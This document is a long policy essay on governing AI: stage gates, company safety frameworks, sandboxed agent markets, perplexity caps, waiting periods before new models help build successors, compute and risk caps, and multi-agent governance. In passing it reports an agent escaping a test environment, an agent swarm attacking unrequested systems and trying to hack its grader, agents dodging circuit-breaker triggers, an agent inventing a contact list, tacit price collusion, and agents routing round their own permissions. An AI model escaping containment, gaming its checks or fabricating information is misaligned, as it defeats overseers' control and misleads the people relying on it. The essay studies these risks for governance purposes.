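Testing one car at a time could not have revealed the queue for remote staff. Medicine has similar cases. The hay fever drug terfenadine, which went on sale in the United States in 1985, was safe for most people who took it alone. But some common antibiotics and antifungal drugs could stop the body from breaking it down, and the build-up sometimes caused fatal heart rhythms. Doctors recognised the danger only after millions of people had taken the drug, and it left the US market in 1998.

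Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty approved AI systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Running 500 cases for each pair alone would take 95,000 tests, and each test could become outdated when a company updates its model.

Some harms appear only across many cases. Nolla's AI can prescribe the antibiotic clindamycin, and heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, even if each prescription suits the patient. Two doctors could agree with every prescription and still miss this effect, because they review patients one at a time. Human doctors contribute to resistance too, but an app that makes prescriptions quick and cheap could add to it.

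Gradual disempowerment is a harm of this kind. Suppose a ministry automates housing claims in twenty steps, and the gate at each step allows it to cut at most 5% of its remaining caseworkers. It could pass every gate and end up with 36% of the caseworkers it started with (0.95^20). The judge might have refused a cut that large at the outset. The gates fail here because each one limits the cut relative to the previous step instead of the starting point.

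Utah's programme has also grown in steps. In April 2026 the state reassured the medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. By October, the state had allowed another company's AI to start them and had approved a third kind of pilot, in which an AI designs pelvic floor exercise plans. The state reviewed each proposal and set tighter limits on the riskier work, so this growth is not evidence of carelessness. But no individual pilot can settle how much medical judgement the state wants to hand over in total. The AI office's annual report to the legislature, which covers all its agreements, would be a natural occasion to ask that question.

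### AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies apply gates to their own models. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards a model above the threshold needs. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their stage gates. OpenAI's version of April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. DeepMind's version of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to some large deployments inside the company. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, relies heavily on regular risk reports.

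In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each judged that an important threshold had been met. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with their safeguards off and reported in December that they broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

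Neither threshold kept either company from releasing its newest flagship model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before its announcement. The thresholds trigger safeguards and do not ban a model, so these releases don't mean that the companies broke their own rules. But the company that wants to release a model usually also decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

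A gate before public release can also come too late. A company may use a new model internally for months to write software and run experiments, so the model can speed up research or weaken the company's security before any customer sees it. Gates before internal use are meant to address this, and some proposals would add a waiting period before a model helps build its successor.

Outside evaluators now have a better view of this internal use. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

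In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

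Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for public authorities that can restrict what a bank does. METR can inform the public but cannot stop Anthropic from training or using a model.

These frameworks are a reasonable response to one very dangerous model, but they do much less about the risks from many ordinary ones. An agent that negotiates prices for a supermarket may not come near any threshold for weapons, hacking or self-improvement, and the same is true of the agents that replace buyers at every rival chain. Once a model passes its gate, a million companies can use it without anyone checking their combined effect.

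### A seven-stage gate for upgrades

Gates can also apply each time a company updates part of a system it already uses. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a seven-stage process for new versions of a robot's skills:

1. Register the new version without activating it.
2. Check that it is compatible with the rest of the system.
3. Test it in isolation.
4. Run it in "shadow" mode, where it receives live inputs but controls nothing.
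5. Activate it, with conditions that depend on the setting.
6. Monitor it for changes in behaviour.
7. Restore the old version if necessary, and record what happened.

The compatibility check in the second stage examines whether the new version works, whether existing safety rules cover everything it can do, whether its behaviour has changed, and whether the system could still recover from a failure. Requiring the ability to recover before approval is a particularly good idea for preventing lock-in. Qin and colleagues estimate that without this condition, the share of successful returns to the old version would fall from about 80% to 58%.

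The process was tested on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. After six rounds of upgrades, a robot that accepted every new version completed 72.9% of its tasks, but its unsafe activation rate averaged 60%. The gated robot completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations in fifteen runs. Shadow mode caught 40% of the problems found in testing, including unstable retries that isolated tests missed.

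The absence of unsafe activations in fifteen runs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The researchers also planted the faults themselves and designed them to break the kinds of compatibility that the process checks. The gate may also have removed much of the benefit of upgrading, since a robot that never upgraded completed 65.5% of its tasks. In another test, the process blocked every faulty version under three sets of rules. It also appears to have rejected more than half of the good ones, although the paper labels those figures "false accepts".

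Qin and colleagues did not test groups of robots, and they leave upgrades across a fleet to future work. Shadow mode would be less informative for interacting systems. A new purchasing agent in shadow mode can read real offers from suppliers, but its replies are never sent, so the company would learn what its agent would have said but not how the suppliers' agents would have reacted. After deployment, restoring the old version might not undo the new agent's effects if suppliers had already changed their prices or dismissed their own negotiators.

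### Testing whole markets of agents

Researchers need to let agents interact to see how they respond to each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The sandbox's permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. In a closed sandbox, agents might trade only test money for simulated goods, while in a partly closed one they might buy real services through a few channels that people monitor.

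Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents for high-risk sectors might first have to pass trials in a closed market. They worry most about a crisis spreading from the agents' economy to the human one. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a collapse in US share prices that happened faster than people could respond. A separate currency for agents could give the human economy some protection, provided regulators controlled how people exchanged it for ordinary money.

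*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a market could work. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person might have to confirm a payment before it took effect. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in trading between agents, or one group acquiring an unusual amount of computing power. The breakers could slow a few agents, raise the cost of trading, or pause all but essential activity until people had investigated.

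This is much closer to a gate for many agents, because it tests the market itself. A regulator could introduce a new type of agent, remove a major supplier or plant an error, and watch how the other agents respond. If the result was bad, the regulator could change the market's rules and repeat the test.

But the proposal has a basic difficulty, which the researchers call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, and every connection that allows this can also let harm out. A fully closed market is safe but less realistic, and opening it brings the test closer to an actual deployment. The people who approve transactions at the boundary could also receive more than they can check.

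Agents might learn to pass the test without becoming safer. If a rule pauses trading above 1,000 transactions a second, an agent could avoid the pause by making 999. Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping some secret, as auditors do. They present the scheme as a proposal, and many of its parts do not exist yet.

A test in a closed market could reveal price-fixing, cascading errors or a crash within hours, but it would miss gradual disempowerment, which takes years and involves people. The test would not include workers who lose their bargaining power, students who choose not to learn a skill, or politicians who begin to depend on AI companies for tax revenue. A circuit breaker that reacts to sudden jumps would also miss AI's share of decisions rising by 1% a month.

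Setting up the sandbox is also difficult because many companies and governments influence how open the agents' economy is, and one cautious regulator cannot close it alone. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that without coordination, a large and open agent economy will develop by accident. There would then be no boundary at which to put the gate.

### What a gate on total effects would measure

A gate on total effects would have to look beyond the applicant. Before approving another company's system, the judge would need to know what all the existing systems do together and whether people could still change course. For prescribing in Utah, the measurements might look like this:

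| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| How much of the work AI already does | The share of all new acne prescriptions in the state that any AI issues |
| How much the systems have in common | The share of those prescriptions that depend on the same underlying model |
| Whether people could take over | How long patients would wait if doctors had to handle every case |
| Whether people can still change decisions | How often a challenge from a patient or pharmacist succeeds |
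| How far things have moved | Each of these figures compared with 2024, before the pilots began |

Comparison with a fixed year would catch the ministry that cuts its caseworkers by 5% twenty times. The US Clean Air Act already contains a gate of this kind. In areas with clean air, it allows certain pollutants to rise by only a set amount above a baseline. A company that wants to build a large factory must show that its emissions, combined with those from other new sources, would stay within this allowance. Regulators can refuse a factory with excellent pollution controls if earlier factories have used up the allowance.

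Doing the same for AI would be harder. Scientists know a lot about how air pollution harms people, but nobody knows what share of automated decisions is dangerous, or whether the same share would be dangerous in every field. A fixed allowance would also favour whichever companies arrived first. And the judge would need information from many competing companies, some of which would consider it a trade secret.

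The ability to take over work from AI systems may be the best place to start, because a regulator can test it directly without knowing the right limit for everything else. Bank regulators took a similar approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when they began testing many large banks at once against the same hypothetical recession. An insurance regulator could require every insurer to process claims for a day without its main AI supplier. If the backlog took two months to clear, the regulator would have good reason to delay the next expansion, even if every AI agent had a perfect record.

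## What can limits on AI capabilities prevent?

Capability limits apply to the models that an insurer's suppliers are building, which a regulator cannot influence by delaying the insurer's next expansion.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which restricts what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. For example, cutting off a coding agent's internet access is capability control, and training it to respect its users' wishes is motivation selection. Bostrom's methods of capability control also included "stunting", which limits a system's intelligence or information, and "tripwires", which shut the system down if tests show signs of danger.

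Capability control can protect people even when developers have failed to give a system the right goals. But Bostrom regarded it as a temporary aid, since people would eventually want to use the abilities they were holding back. He also had one superintelligent system in mind. The proposals of 2026 apply something like stunting to a whole industry, and they cap different things:

- the capability of the models that companies develop
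- the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research
- the share of computing power that companies spend on development
- the estimated risk that companies create

### A limit on how well models predict text

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. One of their main reasons was that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

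OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind its rivals. They have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

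Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then give it new text and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

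Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two past results from these tests. Pachocki named a range where he expects further transformative abilities. The other columns assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

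| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What happened, or may happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki proposed that companies not cross a first limit until people could better understand and monitor AI. The companies would agree on a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. The limit would then be a kind of stage gate for the whole industry.

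Companies might have little time to agree on it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

### Why a perplexity limit would leave gaps

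In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss alone, because loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

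Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for results, such as solving a mathematical problem. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 share a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning might be the more dangerous path. One possible reason, based on Christiano's argument about easily measured goals, is that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them.

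A perplexity limit might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would do less if companies moved staff and money from pretraining to later stages, as Kaplan expects.

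Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One splits the document into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.92. The other splits it into 1,800, so its loss per token is 0.67, and it appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem. But each company also tests its models on its own code, so an outside body would need its own secret text and access to unreleased models.

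Laws based on the amount of computing power used in training face a similar problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that many governments' plans assumed AI would advance mainly through larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to models that use more computing power for each answer.

Broader tests of ability would catch improvements from every stage of training, but the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

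### A wait before new models can help build their successors

Some proposals would let companies develop stronger models but restrict their use in AI research. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

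A capability limit is a reasonable response to this danger from many agents, because the possible damage depended on how good the agents were at hacking. A limit on their developer could also have restricted every agent in the swarm at once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

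Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment and could lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

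A waiting period needs a clear starting point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed design in which the company would start the period by sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, which would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a ban on it would give the company a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

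*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time this would gain, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
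| Wait of 14 days for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar result for superintelligence, but they used the same forecasting model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much work as they would have done in 50 days with the new one. Each wait therefore delays them by ten days, so ten waits would delay them by about 100 days.

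Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt a company's competitive position while doing little to slow the industry.

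The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He made the optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, but six waits would still add up to only 84 days. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly when he should stop.

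A longer wait would have a larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a new model arrived every three months and each made research 20% faster, researchers would be using a model three generations old and working at about 58% of the speed the newest model would allow. The wait would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals.

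### Caps on computing power and risk

The nine-month wait is one of four options from Lifland and colleagues. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the ban as a stopgap until a government has rules under which training can resume.

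Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for outside users and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors with access to the company would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast AI was improving. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either these shares or the nine-month wait.

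Safety research and capability research can look alike. A team that studies how a model plans, for example, may also discover how to make it plan better. Under this option, auditors would not have to tell the two apart. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so it would have little reason to pass off valuable capability research as safety research.

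A simpler version would cap only the computing power used for capability research, but someone would then have to define capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count too much as capability research than too little, and they would mostly ignore work that needs little computing power. Regulators would also need regular figures from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

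The last option is a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. For example, Lifland and colleagues describe a rule requiring a company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% each month. Such a limit would let a company advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and would reward it for choosing a slower but safer method.

A constant 1% risk of catastrophe each month comes to about 11% over a year. If five companies each ran at that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 45%. The 1% was only an illustration, but because risks add up across companies, a regulator would need a limit for the whole industry as well as for each company.

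In August, Lifland and colleagues thought a risk ceiling would be ideal if the government could carry it out well. By December, Lifland preferred limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Assessors can count computer chips much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

### Replacing people doesn't require superhuman AI

These limits apply mainly to future models, or to the research that produces them, so they may not prevent companies from replacing people with existing models that become cheaper to run. Suppose a human buyer costs a supermarket chain $30 per negotiation, and an AI agent that negotiates no better costs $40, including the cost of fixing its mistakes. The chain keeps its buyers. If cheaper computing cuts the agent's cost to $25, the chain has a reason to replace them, even though the agent is no more capable than before.

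A limit on AI capabilities could work perfectly and still do little to prevent human disempowerment. Companies could keep using the models they already had, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could continue to run and alter it. Organisations also take years to redesign their work around a new technology, so automation could spread for a long time after AI stopped improving.

| Limit | What it would mainly slow | Effect on companies replacing staff with existing models |
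|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Pretraining of stronger models | Little or none |
| Wait before research use | AI's help in building its successors | Little or none |
| 70% of computing power for outside users | Development of stronger models | Could speed it up |
| Ceiling on estimated risk | Whatever assessors judge dangerous | Depends on what the assessors count |

The waiting period that Anthropic adopted covers only research to improve future models. It would not prevent the company from selling a new model to retailers on the first day.

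Reserving 70% of computing power for outside users could speed up gradual disempowerment. If AI companies had been using more than the remaining 30% for development, the rule would shift some of their chips to paying customers. AI services would become cheaper and more plentiful, and more employers could afford to replace their staff. Westover and Sheffield see a benefit in outside use because it spreads power and knowledge beyond the AI companies. A government might have to choose between letting a few companies keep the best AI to themselves and letting all companies automate sooner.

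A risk ceiling could in principle cover gradual disempowerment, but assessors would struggle to attribute the risk. If a million businesses each replace a few workers with an AI model, it is unclear how much of the resulting risk to assign to the company that built the model. An assessor who counted only what that company's own systems might do would miss nearly all of the risk.

A government could set a much lower cap, but to keep people in most office jobs, it would probably have to ban models that businesses already use for programming and customer service. Voters who rely on those services might object, and none of the 2026 proposals comes close to such a ban. A cap for one purpose is more realistic. For example, a government could bar frontier models from deciding housing claims but allow companies to use them in medical research.

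### Limited agents that reach general ability together

A cap on each model might also fail to limit what a group of models can do. In their work on testing markets of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that each lack it.

In one example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by asking one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then combines the results, so the group can produce a report that no member could have produced alone.

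Businesses have an economic reason to build such groups. The best general model may cost too much for routine work, so they often choose a cheaper one that is good enough for each task. Shared technical standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. People could also supply skills the agents lack. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

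Suppose a cap allows only agents that can handle at most 60% of the tasks in an office. Three agents at that limit, with completely independent gaps in their skills, could together handle about 94% of the tasks (1 − 0.4³) if a coordinator knew which agent to ask. But if all three used the same underlying model, they might fail at the same 40%, and the group could then handle no more tasks than one agent.

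Kim and colleagues' experiments partly support the hypothesis, since centralised teams outperformed single agents when they could divide up the work but had no advantage on average. Adding agents can therefore extend what a system can do, but it does not automatically give the system general ability.

The case for expecting a patchwork of AI systems to reach general ability before any single model does has also weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. Single models have since improved so much that one may get there first. A strict cap on single models could strengthen the case again, because companies that could not buy a stronger model would have more reason to combine weaker ones.

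Testers who examined one model at a time would not notice a patchwork of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve many kinds of problems that none of their members can solve alone. Regulators could also look for clusters of agents that stay closely connected for a long time. A group's ability might grow gradually, or it might jump when someone introduces a better coordinator, even if no individual agent has changed. A capability limit would have to apply to the whole group, but there may be no company that owns the whole group or knows all its members.

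### What extra time could achieve

Slower progress could still help people keep their influence. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would allow much better alignment research, and that society also needs time to decide how to use the technology. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but today's models are capable enough to study.

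Institutions also need time to make laws and train people. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI law from first proposal into force, and many of the rules applied only later. Colleges need years to train new caseworkers or doctors. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain little time by comparison. Lifland expects it to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

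A lasting reduction in the pace of AI adoption also helps much more than a short pause. Suppose AI starts with none of a ministry's decisions and takes over ten percentage points more each year, while the ministry needs six years to train reviewers and build a good appeals system. AI will be making 60% of the decisions by the time the system is ready. A four-month delay would reduce this to about 57%, while halving the pace would reduce it to 30%. However, limits on AI research slow the growth of capability, and nobody knows how much that would slow the spread of AI through ministries and companies.

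If a lasting limit kept AI from doing some important work, institutions would still need the people who did it, and a central assumption of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be false. That would be more valuable than a delay. It is the best argument for using capability limits against gradual disempowerment, but the limit might protect few people. If only 5% of workers remained essential, they could bargain and strike, while everyone else might still lose influence.

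Altman and Brockman's idea of limiting AI relative to human ability could also help people check the advice they receive. In Critch's story, board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people. Such a limit might keep a company's plans simple enough for the board to follow. But people can lose track of even simple decisions if there are too many, as when a manager could understand any order an agent places but can't read 100,000 of them a day.

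### Limiting control instead of intelligence

A different approach is to restrict what AI systems can reach and change, however intelligent they are. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an agent's competence, or impact on the world, into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C.

Each letter is a score from 0 to 1. I is intelligence, which Luuk defines as how efficiently an agent picks ideas that turn out to work. K is the agent's useful knowledge, and C is control, the actions its permissions, tools and physical access allow. The three terms stand for discovering something new and acting on it, following a known procedure, and using authority alone.

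An agent that decides disability claims might have modest intelligence (0.4), some knowledge (0.5) and a lot of control (0.8), giving it a competence of 1.36. Halving its intelligence reduces its competence by only 6%, while halving its control reduces it by 50%.

The formula makes this conclusion almost inevitable. Control multiplies every term, so halving it always halves competence, but removing intelligence completely never reduces competence by more than a third. Luuk presents the formula as a minimal scheme that satisfies a few plausible assumptions. It illustrates the argument well but is not independent evidence for it.

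Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing ideas. More intelligent agents choose better ideas, but all agents take the same time to run a test. The chance of choosing a productive idea is β + (1 − β)r, where β measures the agent's intelligence and r is the share of available ideas that are productive. If r is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses a productive idea 91% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore only about 4.8 times as fast, and it could never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive ideas were.

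In a simulated digital setting with quick tests, the agent with a β of 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as the one with a β of 0.1. When Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. In a setting that required slow physical experiments, even a perfect agent needed about 95 times as long as in the digital one. These results depend on the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test or bypass an authorisation.

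Luuk was mainly answering the fear that one superintelligent system could gain overwhelming power within days. Slow physical experiments are much less reassuring about a process that takes decades. But the emphasis on control suits gradual disempowerment better than a cap on intelligence does, because people can lose influence by giving authority to ordinary systems. The disability agent matters because its decisions determine whether people can pay their rent, even if it would score badly on a mathematics test.

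Even if limits leave each agent with only a little authority, a thousand agents could together make most of a ministry's decisions. Approval steps also cost money, especially for a company whose agents could otherwise act in seconds. Like Critch's directors, a retailer might therefore give up some oversight to keep up with its rivals.

Limits on intelligence and control would probably work better together than either would alone. Luuk treats hacking as a way for an agent to gain control, so a limit on hacking ability would help keep agents within their permissions. But no limit on intelligence would stop a company from giving its agents more permissions.

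## How can rules be matched to where and how widely AI is deployed?

Permissions are only one part of an AI system's deployment scope, and a rule based on only one part can overstate or understate how much a deployment matters. An AI agent that drafts marketing emails for ten million shoppers affects far more people than one that decides disability claims for 10,000, but its mistakes are less likely to leave someone unable to pay their rent.

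### What makes a deployment large

The scope of an insurer's claims agent can be narrow or broad in at least six ways.

| What to ask | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| How many people does it affect? | Customers in one town | Every claimant in a country |
| What could a mistake cost them? | A fridge full of food | A year's income |
| How much does it do before a person checks? | Recommends a payout | Pays or refuses without review |
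| What can it reach and change? | Reads claims and policies | Moves money, edits records and starts other agents |
| What does it link to? | The insurer's own software | The agents of hospitals, banks and customers |
| How hard is it to replace? | Staff could take over tomorrow | The staff have left and there is no second supplier |

Laws tend to measure how widely an AI system is deployed by its number of users, because users are the easiest thing to count. But a system often affects people who never use it, such as a claimant who never sees the software that refuses her claim. The most important measure for lock-in is how hard the system is to replace.

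Different parts of a deployment's scope can multiply each other's effects. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 1% of them for the same reason. Staff who review refusals daily can catch the problem after about ten people have lost money, but if they review refusals every three months, about 900 people will have.

### Who has authority over the agents

In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents have in common:

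- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations control their own agents and accept shared rules.
- In open environments, agents meet without any common authority.

A system's tier depends on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance, so one outside agent can move the whole system into a different tier. This matters because an insurer can rewrite its own agents but not those run by others. A single agent that reads claims for spoiled food, compares them with policies and recommends payouts could pass through all three tiers.

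### One organisation in charge

At first, the claims agent works only with the insurer's other agents. An intake agent reads each customer's message and passes on the details. If that agent writes only "this customer lost food in the storm", the claims agent may have to guess the policy and the date. Reid and colleagues recommend a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields such as policy number, date and amount. An empty field signals that the claims agent should stop and ask. They cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification.

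False information can also spread through shared files. In mid-2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An insurer could reduce this risk by labelling each file with its creator and the evidence it is based on.

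An agent can also use another agent to do something it isn't authorized to do itself. The claims agent, which can't make payments, might send a request to a payment agent that treats the request as already approved. The payment agent should therefore check for approval every time. When staff shut down an agent, they also need to shut down any helpers it has started.

The insurer can keep human reviewers from falling behind by limiting how many decisions each one reviews, pausing the agents when the queue grows too long, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills to judge the rest.

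The insurer can apply all of these controls itself, even if it rents the underlying model from a supplier. The hardest part is testing the agents together, because they adapt to one another.

### Several organisations under shared rules

The insurer then joins a platform where its claims agent deals with the agents of repair firms and appliance shops. Structured forms no longer prevent every misunderstanding, because two organisations can read the same field differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, written as 03-07-2026, and the supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates for 3 July.

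The organisations also have different interests. The repair firms' agents might each learn that rivals match price cuts but also follow price rises, so raising prices is most profitable. They could learn this without being told to collude or exchanging a message. Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, which used simpler pricing software. Reid and colleagues report that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted the software.

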